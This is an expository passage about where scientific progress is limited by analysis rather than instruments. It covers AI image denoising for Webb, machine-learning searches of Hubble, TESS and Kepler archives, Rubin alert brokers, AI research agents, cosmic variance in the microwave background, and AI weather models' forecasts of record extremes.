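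Reliability matters as much as range. If a disturbance knocks the mirrors out of alignment with the laser, recovery can take 30 to 90 minutes. A controller that increased the range by 10% but cut observing time by a quarter would detect about as many events as before (1.1³ × 0.75 ≈ 1). Upgrades take the detectors offline for much longer. In April, LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *LIGO, VIRGO AND KAGRA OBSERVING RUN PLANS* (2026) listed a six-month run starting in late October or mid-November, with the date of the next long run under review.

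### Learning to remove noise from Webb's images

ASTERIS, the neural network that detected sources about one magnitude fainter than those detectable in an ordinary stack of Webb images, processes exposures after the telescope has taken them. Guo and colleagues had no noise-free pictures of the sky to train it on, so they used noisy ones. They divided 16 exposures of the same field into two sets of eight and trained the network to reproduce one set from the other.

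Both sets show the same sky, but their noise is independent. If s is a pixel's true brightness, f is the network's estimate and σ is the typical noise in the second set, then

average squared error = (f − s)² + σ²

The network can't reduce σ², because nothing in the first set predicts the noise in the second. It can reduce the error only by bringing f closer to s. If s is 5 and σ is 2, an estimate of 5 gives an average squared error of 4, while an estimate of 6 gives 5. The network therefore learns to estimate the true brightness from noisy data alone. The method fails if a fault appears at the same place in both sets, since the network would learn to treat the fault as part of the sky. Astronomers reduce this risk by moving the telescope slightly between exposures.

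ASTERIS changes only the faint parts of an image. The software sets aside anything more than three times brighter than the typical background noise, combines it in the usual way and puts it back.

To check for false and missed sources, the team planted 50,000 artificial points of light in 2,000 backgrounds made from real Webb exposures. They measured *completeness*, the share of planted sources the software found, and *purity*, the share of its detections that were real. The one-magnitude gain is at 90% completeness, where an earlier noise-removal network gained only 0.1 magnitudes. At 90% purity, ASTERIS's advantage over stacking was more than 1.5 magnitudes, so its extra detections did not come simply from accepting more false ones.

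The team also checked whether ASTERIS altered the sources it found. It did not noticeably widen the points of light, whereas the earlier network did, and it introduced no consistent error in their brightness.

These tests used data similar to the training images. The Webb-trained network produced some false sources when the team applied it to images from Subaru, a ground-based telescope in Hawaii. The team had to train a new version on Subaru images, which have more background light and blurring from the atmosphere.

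ASTERIS also found 162 candidates for very distant galaxies in one of Webb's deepest images, about three times as many as earlier searches. It recovered all the galaxies already confirmed there, and three-quarters of its candidates were new. Their distances are estimated from their colours, and a closer galaxy can sometimes have similar colours. Confirming the candidates therefore requires spectra, which need much longer exposures because they spread the light over many wavelengths, so the improved analysis has increased the demand for telescope time.

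### Why photon noise sets a limit

An image also contains noise that has no pattern to learn. Suppose 10,000 photons of background light reach a small patch of the detector during an exposure, and a faint galaxy adds 300. The total varies randomly by about √10,300, or 101, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.0. If the electronics add correlated noise of 100, the total noise rises to 142 and the ratio falls to 2.1. Perfect software could bring the ratio back to 3.0 by removing the correlated noise, but the random variation in the photons would remain because one photon's arrival doesn't help predict the next. Improving on 3.0 would take more photons or outside knowledge about the galaxy.

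This makes a gain of one magnitude surprisingly large. It is equivalent to reducing the noise by a factor of 2.5, and so its variance by a factor of 6.3. To do this purely by removing noise, ASTERIS would have to remove about 84% of the variance in an ordinary stack. That seems too much for images in which background photons contribute much of the noise. Some of the gain probably comes from what the network has learned about how stars and galaxies look in Webb images.

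### Searching for new detector layouts

Software can also help design the next instrument. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Ten optical elements can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one by one, so the team simulated a large grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with 187 to 463 adjustable numbers depending on its size. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the software could gradually turn one layout into another by adjusting these numbers.

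The search ran about 1,000 optimisations in parallel and used 1.5 million processor-hours. When the team scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the software exploited the gaps by producing detectors that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies and almost no others.

The team compared its designs with LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade, after optimising more than 50 of Voyager's settings for the same frequencies. The paper reports 50 designs that beat the optimised Voyager, although its breakdown by purpose adds up to 59, including 39 for studying what happens just after two neutron stars collide. The best of those 39 was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager in its frequency range, and the team cubed that gain to estimate that it would detect about 69 times as many events. The best design for exploding stars was 1.6 times as sensitive, for an estimated 3.8 times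 as many events. The second estimate is less convincing, because the waves from exploding stars are probably so weak that detectors could find them only in our own galaxy and its neighbours, which are not evenly spread.

Many of the designs share an unfamiliar layout, in which two lasers feed the arms from the sides instead of one laser feeding both from the corner. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser. Synchronizing two lasers exactly may be beyond current technology, though engineers could split the beam from one laser instead.

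Most of the designs would not need new kilometre-long tunnels, but they are still far from ready to build. The main comparisons left out thermal noise, the random jiggling of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it, the noise was unacceptably high in designs that bounced light between very small, closely spaced mirrors. They repeated the optimisation with those mirrors at least five metres apart, but the general-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full sensitivity at low frequencies. They did not study in detail how to control the designs or how well the designs would tolerate noise and lost light, leaving both to later work. Control could be a serious problem, since each LIGO detector already needs more than 300 controllers.

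A design program also needs to account for construction costs. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) reports that an unrestricted optimiser simply made the arms longer. The researchers then added penalties for crossing roads, digging tunnels, building bridges and placing the ends too close to the edge of the site.

### Better data, better use of data, and assumptions

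Deep Loop Shaping removes technical noise before LIGO records data. With a quieter mirror, the data can show a weak gravitational wave that noise would otherwise have hidden. The data processing inequality limits only what can be extracted from data already recorded, so it does not limit this gain.

Software can also remove some technical faults after the measurement. In one of Webb's observing modes, electrical charge from bright pixels leaks into their neighbours and blurs the image. The University of Sydney's *How Sydney students fixed the focus on the James Webb Space Telescope* describes AMIGO, which uses simulations and neural networks to model the telescope's optics and electronics so that it can correct the blur. This restored the mode's full sensitivity without new hardware. Astronomers can check such a correction by observing ordinary stars, whose images should be sharp points.

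ASTERIS is harder to classify. A star's light spreads over several pixels in a known pattern, and combining those pixels recovers signal that a pixel-by-pixel average leaves unused. But the network may also fill in faint details because most galaxies in its training images had them, which would add an assumption to the measurement. The artificial sources were all isolated points, so tests with them could not show whether this happens.

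Guo and colleagues tested more complicated shapes in real images. For the stretched image of one distant galaxy, ASTERIS raised the similarity to a much deeper picture from 0.59 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. A stricter test would plant faint objects with shapes unlike anything in the training images. If ASTERIS missed them or made them look like ordinary galaxies, astronomers would have reason to doubt its pictures of anything new.

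## Discoveries waiting in existing astronomical and satellite archives

ASTERIS found its candidate galaxies in exposures Webb had already taken, and astronomers have long made discoveries in old data. *AI Reaches for the Stars* (Offner, 2026) reports that more than half of the papers based on Hubble observations have used archival data every year since 2003. Machine learning now makes it practical to search a whole archive at once. These searches are the best evidence that some fields are limited by analysis rather than data, although most of what they have found is still unconfirmed.

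### A hundred million Hubble images

O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, searched the Hubble archive for unusual objects. Each cutout is a small image centred on one source. Their neural network, AnomalyMatch, went through them all in two and a half days. A person looking at one per second for eight hours a day would need more than nine years.

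The researchers were looking for planet-forming discs seen edge-on and began with only three examples. The network ranked unlabelled images by how unusual they looked, and the researchers labelled some of the highest-ranked ones and trained the network again. By the end they had labelled 375 unusual images and 1,025 ordinary ones.

They then inspected the 5,000 images with the highest scores. Many showed the same objects, and removing duplicates left 1,339 objects. O'Ryan classified each one by its shape and checked whether earlier papers mentioned it. He judged 163, about 12%, to be ordinary. The rest included 629 merging galaxies and 140 possible gravitational lenses, 86 of which were previously unrecorded. The paper counts 810 unrecorded objects, but its breakdown by type suggests only about 750 of these were unusual. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with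 help from AI* (2026) counts more than 1,300 "true anomalies", which must include most of the ordinary objects.

The new lenses are only candidates, because a spiral arm can look like a lensed arc. Astronomers would need to model them or observe them again to be sure. Nobody knows how many unusual objects ranked below the top 5,000. The search also found no new edge-on discs, its original target. Hubble has rarely observed such discs through the colour filter used for these images, and better software can't make up for the missing observations.

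### Planets in old light curves

NASA's TESS satellite has measured the brightness of hundreds of millions of stars since 2018. A planet passing in front of its star dims it by a fraction

depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

Seen from a distant star, Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1% when passing in front of it, and the Earth would dim it by 84 parts per million. Two stars that eclipse each other can cause similar dips in brightness, especially in TESS images, where one pixel often contains several stars. Astronomers therefore call a promising signal a *candidate*. They call it *validated* if a statistical calculation gives at least a 99% probability that it is a planet, and *confirmed* if other observations establish that it is one, ideally by measuring the planet's mass from the wobble of its star.

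Roth, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *The T16 Planet Hunt*, used machine learning to search 54 million stars in TESS's first year of data, many of them fainter than those in earlier searches. They found 10,091 new candidate planets, more than doubling the known number of candidates without any new survey observations. So far they have followed up one, using a 6.5-metre telescope in Chile, and confirmed that it is a giant planet on a five-day orbit. They chose a promising signal, so its confirmation is weak evidence about the other candidates, and they have not measured how many of those are false. In an earlier TESS search, about half of the candidates were probably false.

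Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN*. They searched 2.26 million brighter stars with software trained on simulated planets and simulated false signals. When they recalculated the probabilities with more precise orbital estimates, 77 of 220 apparently validated candidates fell below the 99% threshold, and the team left them out.

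| Search | Searched | New candidates | Newly validated or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyMatch | 99.6 million Hubble cutouts | 86 gravitational lenses | none |
| T16 | 54 million TESS stars | 10,091 planets | 1 confirmed |
| RAVEN | 2.26 million TESS stars | over 1,000 planets | 118 validated, 31 of them newly detected |

The candidates that software finds in archives are not always new. NASA reported that its ExoMiner++ software had identified 7,000 candidates in TESS data. *ExoMiner++* (2025) gives the figure as 7,330 of 147,568 signals, and those 7,330 correspond to 1,868 objects already on astronomers' lists. The earlier ExoMiner added to the count of planets by validating 370 from Kepler data (*NASA AI model that found 370 exoplanets now digs into TESS data*, 2026).

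By March 2026, astronomers had confirmed 760 of nearly 8,000 TESS candidates, a rate of roughly 100 a year. If half of T16's new candidates are real, confirming them at that rate would take about fifty years.

### Where Kepler's data run out

Kepler stopped observing in 2018, but its data are still producing discoveries. A neural network searched data from nearly 200,000 of its stars, and after people inspected the output, the search yielded ten new transits by comets (*Search for exocomets transits in Kepler light curves*, 2025). *An Independent Search for Small Long-period Planets in Kepler Data I* (Ivashtenko and Zackay, 2025) found about 50 signals that probably come from real planets.

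Planets like the Earth are harder. The strength of a repeated signal is

signal-to-noise = (depth / noise per transit) × √(number of transits)

Kepler observed its main field for four years, long enough for about four transits of an Earth-like planet. Each transit would dim a Sun-like star by about 84 parts per million. The telescope's designers expected noise of about 20 parts per million per transit, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 84/20 × √4, or 8.4, safely above the detection threshold of 7.1. But the stars flickered more than expected. With noise of 30 parts per million, the ratio is only 5.6, and reaching the threshold would take seven transits, or three more years of observations.

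Robnik and Seljak (2025), in *Reassessment of Kepler's habitable zone Earth-like exoplanets with data-driven null-signal templates*, found a better way to judge these weak signals. They searched each star's data for dips at irregular intervals, which a planet would not produce, so anything they found was a false alarm. This gave them a separate false-alarm rate for each star. Of the candidates they re-examined, 29 had less than a 1% chance of being a false alarm, including seven that astronomers had not counted as confirmed. Kepler-186f, one of the best-known Earth-sized planets, had a 20% chance. Ground-based telescopes can't settle the doubtful cases because the stars' wobbles are too small for them to measure.

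Planets with long orbits pose a similar problem. *Exploring Long-period Architectures* (2026) reports four new Kepler candidates, but two of them passed in front of their stars only once during the observations, so astronomers can narrow down their orbital periods but not determine them exactly.

### Ten million alerts a night

Rubin should add about 20 terabytes a night to the archives, rather than the 30 that Tyson expected in 2010. Its software looks for changes by *image subtraction*. It averages earlier pictures of a patch of sky into a reference image, blurs this to match the atmosphere on the night, and calculates

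difference = new image − blurred reference image

Anything unchanged disappears, leaving objects that have brightened, faded or moved, and the software sends out an alert for each one. *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) forecasts up to ten million alerts a night, 10 to 20 times as many as from current surveys, each sent within about a minute. At ten million alerts, the rate would average nearly 280 a second over a ten-hour night.

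Alerts go first to seven *brokers*, services that compare them with existing catalogues, classify them and pick out those worth observing further (*RevolIACT*, 2026). Lasair, the British broker, lets astronomers build their own filters (*Euclid*, 2026). This step is analysis-limited. One older system, Kowalski, can handle only about a million alerts a night, and better software and more computers can raise that limit.

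Sorting also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose 100 of the night's ten million alerts come from a rare kind of explosion. If a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of the alerts it flags are real examples. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would raise that to about 91% and save much telescope time.

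Even with perfect sorting, astronomers could not closely study most of the explosions. To learn what an exploding star is made of and how fast its debris is moving, they need a spectrum, usually within weeks. Rubin's scientists have predicted that it will find about a million supernovae a year for ten years. The largest planned follow-up programme, on the 4MOST instrument in Chile, aims to take spectra of about 30,000 exploding stars and similar events over five years, or 6,000 a year. That is 0.6% of Rubin's predicted yearly total. Other telescopes will add more, but the share will be far below the roughly 10% of newly reported events that received a spectrum before Rubin.

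Many of Rubin's discoveries will also be too faint for the telescopes that now take spectra of new discoveries. Rubin can detect objects about four magnitudes (about 40 times) fainter than the main survey that supplied alerts before it. Where background light dominates, a spectrum of the same quality for an object 40 times fainter takes about 1,600 times as long on the same telescope. Solving the sorting problem therefore moves the shortage to large telescopes with spectrographs, which are among the slowest instruments to build more of.

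Astronomers can answer some questions without taking a spectrum of every explosion. In 2024 the Dark Energy Survey measured the expansion of the universe using 1,635 supernovae, most of which machine learning had classified from their changing brightness and colour. The team still needed spectra of the host galaxies to find their distances, but could take those later because galaxies don't fade. This approach depends on knowing how often the classifier is wrong. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists trustworthy uncertainties among the main requirements for using AI in this work. Astronomers still need to take a spectrum of an unfamiliar kind of explosion before it fades.

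Old archives can also save Rubin time. An object 40 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is takes about 250 years to orbit it, so a few months of observations leave its path uncertain. *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* (2026) uses Rubin's alerts to look for such objects in older pictures from another telescope. A match would immediately add years to the record of an object's movement.

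### From satellite pictures to maps

Satellite archives contain decades of pictures, but each map of crops or forests made from them used to require a separate project. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in July 2025, does much of the processing in advance. It summarises a year of optical, radar and other data as 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. The network learned to do this largely by reconstructing satellite measurements from the numbers, so people did not need to label the pictures. Google has published the numbers for every year since 2017.

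The numbers aren't labelled "wheat" or "forest". To map oil palm, a researcher has to supply places where it is known to grow and places where it doesn't, and a simple classifier then looks for squares with similar numbers. The developers compared AlphaEarth with other methods on a range of mapping tasks, including a European survey in which people visit sites and record what covers the ground. Its errors were about 24% smaller on average. If a competing map were wrong in 20% of places, a reduction of that size would leave about 15% wrong. The advantage fell to roughly 10% with ten labelled examples of each type of land, and 4% with one.

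Researchers also need ground measurements to find out how accurate a map is. If a map is right at 85% of 400 randomly chosen sites, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. To halve that error, researchers would have to visit 1,600 sites in total.

The location of field sites matters as much as their number. In 2020 Pierre Ploton and colleagues tested a satellite-based map of forest biomass in central Africa. The map seemed to explain more than half of the variation when they checked it against randomly withheld field data, but almost none when they kept the test areas well away from the training areas. Better features make each field visit more useful, but regions that nobody has visited remain gaps, and researchers can't go back to 2017 to check what was growing in a field.

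### AI agents that analyse data

Agents built on language models can now plan an analysis, write the code and interpret the result. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works on a dataset and a research goal for up to twelve hours. In an average run, the agent executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The paper reports seven discoveries in fields such as neuroscience and materials science, three of which reproduced findings that people had already made. Collaborating research groups estimated that a full run did about six months of their work.

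Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Each report has about 34 statements, so around seven would be wrong, and the reader would not know which. If a conclusion depended on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all five would be right only 32% of the time. Checking 34 statements at half an hour each would take 17 hours, which is worthwhile if the estimate of six months is even roughly right.

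Agents in astronomy have had similar trouble with interpretation. In *ASTRA*, White (2026) asked agents to analyse filaments of gas in space and judge whether gravity or internal pressure was stronger. They fitted the data well but rarely derived the value at which the two balance. When White gave them a wrong value, they used it in all six runs. His own system, ASTRA, avoids this because it is programmed to derive the value every time. This is a single task set by the developer of a rival tool, so it is modest evidence about agents in general. White also cites a 2025 test in which leading agents succeeded in fewer than a fifth of attempts to replicate astrophysics papers. Models have improved considerably since, so that figure is probably out of date.

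A second researcher can rerun an agent's code in an afternoon, but checking a new planet or gravitational lens that the agent proposes may require a night on a large telescope. An agent that produces proposals faster will make the queue for telescope time longer.

### Telling an analysis limit from an instrument limit

Reanalysis of an archive can find an object only if an instrument recorded its signal. In October 2026, astronomers announced that the Rubin Observatory had found a possible dwarf planet beyond Pluto, 2026 ED138. Megan Schwamb, a planetary scientist quoted in LSST:UK's *First dwarf planet candidate discovered by Rubin* (2026), said earlier surveys had suggested that one or two such large, bright objects remained to be found in parts of the sky they had searched less well.

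If the data should contain a signal, researchers can test their software on signals they know are there. The T16 search missed 766 of 1,629 known TESS candidates that were strong enough for it to detect, mostly because of strict checks meant to remove false ones. Some of the missed candidates were false, but at least 86 were confirmed planets, so the same data probably contain more undiscovered planets. If software already recovers nearly every signal above the noise, a better version will find little more.

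Another test is to discard half the data at random and repeat the analysis. If the error grows by about 41%, as the square-root rule predicts, more observations of the same kind should help. If the error hardly changes, the cause is more likely a poor method or an error shared by all the observations, and more of the same data would help little. The test can miss a method that wastes a fixed share of the information in any dataset, so it works best alongside a comparison of several methods.

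What researchers do after finishing an analysis also helps show what limits the question. If they can settle the remaining doubts with existing archives, the question is still analysis-limited, but if they apply for telescope time or send people into the field, it has become instrument-limited.

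## One sky and one Earth history: samples that cannot be enlarged

For some questions, more telescope time would not help either. Cosmologists have already measured the largest patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can observe, almost as well as anyone can from Earth, and they have no other sky to compare them with.

### Cosmic variance

The *cosmic microwave background* is light that has travelled almost freely since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Its temperature varies across the sky by only around one part in 100,000. Theory predicts the typical size of these differences at each angular scale, but the positions of the warm and cold patches are random.

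Cosmologists break the map into patterns labelled by a number ℓ, with patches roughly 180/ℓ degrees across. There are 2ℓ + 1 independent patterns for each ℓ, and the power C at that scale is the average of their squared strengths. If the strengths are random draws from a bell curve, the measured power differs from the theoretical value by a typical fraction

ΔC/C = √(2 / (2ℓ + 1))

At ℓ = 2, the sky has only five patterns, so the uncertainty is √(2/5), or about 63%. It falls to 31% at ℓ = 10, 7% at ℓ = 200 and 2.4% at ℓ = 1,800. This uncertainty, called cosmic variance, would remain even with a perfect instrument that saw the whole sky. The Milky Way hides part of the sky, which makes the uncertainty somewhat larger.

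The European satellite Planck, which observed from 2009 to 2013, reached this limit on most of the scales it measured. *Planck 2018 results. I. Overview and the cosmological legacy of Planck* (2018) reports that sampling uncertainty exceeded instrument noise in the temperature data up to about ℓ = 1,800, where patches are a tenth of a degree across. Planck measured the equivalent of 1.43 million patterns, compared with 150,000 for the earlier American satellite WMAP. These patterns determine five of the six adjustable numbers in the standard model of cosmology to within 1%, so cosmic variance matters much less for those numbers than for questions about only the largest patterns.

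Some of those largest patterns look strange. Temperature differences are slightly stronger on one side of the sky than the other, patterns with odd ℓ are stronger than those with even ℓ, and the southern sky has an unusually large cold spot. Both satellites recorded these anomalies, so they are real features of the sky. Each is a two- to three-sigma result, which would occur by chance in roughly 5% to 0.3% of skies.

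But cosmologists have examined the map in many ways. If they ran 20 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would have an 18% chance of at least one. Scientists would normally repeat the test on new data, but a better temperature map would show the same patterns, so *Planck 2018 results. VII. Isotropy and Statistics of the CMB* (2019) uses polarisation data instead.

### Other views of the same universe

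The background light is slightly polarised, meaning its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. The polarisation is only partly correlated with the temperature, so it provides some independent information about the early universe. Cosmologists can also choose their tests before they see new polarisation data. Planck's polarisation measurements were too noisy to settle whether the anomalies also appear in the polarisation. LiteBIRD, a Japanese-led satellite planned for the 2030s, should get close to the cosmic-variance limit for the main polarisation signal.

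Banday, Gimeno-Amo and colleagues simulated how much this could help in *LiteBIRD Science Goals and Forecasts. E-mode Anomalies* (2025). In one set of simulated skies, they made the polarisation fit Planck's temperature map, as the standard model requires if the anomalies are flukes. In the other, they drew both temperature and polarisation at random. Polarisation alone could not distinguish the two sets. Combining it with temperature worked better, and the most powerful general test rejected the fluke explanation with 99% confidence in 51% of the random skies.

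The cold spot should be easier to test. If it is a fluke, it should have a faint polarised counterpart of predictable strength, and LiteBIRD would fail to detect this only 2.5% of the time. These figures are ideal because the simulations left out instrument noise and leftover light from the Milky Way.

Distant galaxy clusters could reveal how the background light looks from elsewhere in the universe. In 1997 Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb pointed out that electrons in a cluster scatter this light and polarise it slightly. The polarisation depends on the ℓ = 2 pattern at the cluster, where the background light comes from a different part of the early universe than the light reaching Earth. Measuring many clusters would therefore add to the five patterns visible from Earth. But the pattern is almost the same at neighbouring clusters, so a thousand clusters would provide far fewer than a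 thousand independent samples. The signal is typically less than a ten-millionth of a kelvin, and astronomers had not detected it by the mid-2020s.

A third method compares several kinds of galaxy in the same volume of space. Some kinds cluster more strongly than others. If matter in a region is denser than average by a fraction δ, two kinds of galaxy might exceed their average numbers by

n₁ = b₁δ and n₂ = b₂δ

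The ratio n₁/n₂ equals b₁/b₂ whatever the value of δ, so cosmologists can measure it precisely even if the volume is unusual. This is useful because some theories of the early universe predict that the ratio changes with scale. Cosmologists can't get the typical size of δ from the ratio, however, and their estimate of that size is still subject to cosmic variance.

In 2013 Chris Blake and colleagues applied a version of this method to 178,579 galaxies and measured the growth of cosmic structure with errors 10–20% smaller than those from a single kind of galaxy. Random variation in the number of galaxies limits the gain, so denser surveys should do better. This is the only one of the three methods that has improved a measurement.

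### One climate record

Thermometer records cover enough of the Earth to estimate its average temperature since about 1850. Over that time, greenhouse gases have warmed the planet, particles from pollution and volcanoes have cooled it, and natural variations such as El Niño have moved heat between the ocean and the air. Researchers cannot rerun the period without human emissions to see what would have happened.

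This makes it harder to estimate *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A simple estimate is

S = F × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.9 watts per square metre. ΔT is the warming so far, ΔF is the extra heating that caused it, and ΔN is the increase in heat that the planet, mainly the ocean, is still absorbing. If ΔT is 1 °C, ΔF is 2.2 and ΔN is 0.6, the sensitivity is 2.4 °C. If natural variation had hidden a tenth of a degree of warming, the sensitivity would be 2.7 °C. If pollution had cooled the planet more than expected, so that ΔF was 1.6, it would be 3.9 °C.

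Where the warming occurs also matters. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed much more than the eastern part, a pattern that favours reflective low clouds and lets more heat escape to space. If the pattern arose partly by chance and later fades, the formula's estimate of sensitivity will have been too low. A second Earth with the same emissions might have warmed in a different pattern, but we have a record of only one Earth.

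Ancient climates provide larger changes to study. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was roughly 5 °C colder, and ice sheets, lower greenhouse gases and dust had reduced heating by around 8 watts per square metre. The climate was close to balance, so ΔN was near zero and the formula gives 3.9 × 5 / 8, or 2.4 °C. If the planet was 6 °C colder, the formula gives 2.9 °C. Natural variation matters less for such a large change, but researchers must infer the temperatures from fossils and chemical traces. Clouds may also respond differently in a cold world.

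Volcanic eruptions are brief natural experiments. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by up to about half a degree, which let researchers check how water vapour responds to a change in temperature. The cooling ended too soon to test slow changes in the ocean, and an El Niño was warming the planet at the same time.

Large ensembles of climate model runs help separate natural from forced change. Researchers run the same model many times with the same emissions, changing the starting temperatures by as little as a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Chaos gives each run different natural variations. The average of the runs shows the model's response to emissions, and their spread shows how far a single history could differ from that average by chance. Researchers still need real measurements to check whether the model gets the response and the amount of natural variation right.

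From 1979, major reports usually gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5 °C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2020 Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues narrowed the range to 2.6–3.9 °C by combining the instrumental record, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes.

### Training without the strongest storms

AI weather models learn from the same single history, mostly through ERA5. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* describes a *gray swan* as an extreme event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. Researchers can create an artificial gray swan by removing extreme events from the training data.

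In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FourCastNet after removing every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version with a random quarter missing but the strong storms left in. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

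The control version forecast the storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals, although pressures in the real storms fell below 970. When the team started it from an already strong storm, it forecast that the storm would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather and storm tracks about as well as the other versions, so standard tests would not have revealed the problem.

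Sun and colleagues then removed strong storms in either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic from the training data. Both versions of the model forecast that every test storm in the affected region would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. Strong storms in other oceans had taught the model something useful. Deep storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because they get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses rather than from condensing water vapour.

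FourCastNet is an older model that gives a single forecast, and newer ones do better on real storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested models that produce ensembles. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds, as did the company's earlier GenCast. Both models were first trained on ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak.

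*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model also trained on a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of storm track, strength and size gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models. This suggests that part of the problem with wind strength came from ERA5, so researchers could reduce it with records they already had.

### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models on events that broke local monthly records set between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring map cells. The AI models mostly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model overall, but did worse on the record-breaking events. Their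 errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling.

The three models each give a single forecast and were mostly trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 38 °C or 42 °C. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 40 °C, but it will look two degrees too low in a test limited to days that reached 42 °C. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted single forecasts from both kinds of model into probabilities in the same way and included days without extremes. The AI forecasts, particularly those from GraphCast and FuXi, were then the most informative in most comparisons. The conversion used the same data as the test, so the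 results show what information the forecasts contained, not how well they would have worked in real time.

Ensembles allow a more direct test. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so many of its misses occurred because the ensemble's spread was too narrow. The AI models still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

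Wessel and colleagues also used records from 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the public 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the events may therefore have been less extreme than weather in its training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. In two-day forecasts of heat beyond those records, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble.

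For heat far beyond the records, the lead grew to 55–62%, but only 28 cases in the data were that extreme. Most of the lead came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases where such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse. Results for wind were mixed. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that Zhang's ranking for temperature could reverse when they scored every model against the same dataset.

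These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. A temperature of 40 °C was a record for London in 2022, but the training data for a global model include many such days in Spain. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms in every region from the training data, so their model had nothing similar to learn from. Repeating their experiment with a newer ensemble model would show how much of the failure was due to the missing storms and how much to FourCastNet itself.

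### A warmer ocean

Climate change is a harder test, because the modern record includes no period when the planet was 4 °C warmer. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models from six groups, nearly all trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The models then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea-surface temperatures, with the last ten years as a test.

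Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate more closely than an established physics-based model, though they had been trained on the dataset used to score them. Most also underestimated warming trends, even during the training years. When the organisers raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 °C or 4 °C, the AI models' predictions varied widely. Physics-based models predict that land will warm more than the ocean. At least two of the AI models came close to this pattern, but three implausibly predicted that parts of the land would cool.

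The organisers excluded carbon dioxide levels from the models' inputs. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could infer the date from its level and memorise when each major El Niño happened. But an earlier version of one model that did use carbon dioxide reproduced the warming trend, while the version without it did not. With many independent climate histories, a network could learn which changes always follow a rise in carbon dioxide and which happened only once.

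### Fixed, growing and extendable samples

The largest temperature patterns in the cosmic microwave background are effectively fixed. The light arriving each year comes from slightly further away, but the patterns would take many millions of years to change noticeably. Past weather is fixed too. Historians can still find records of it in old ships' logbooks, but nobody can now measure the deep ocean as it was in 1900.

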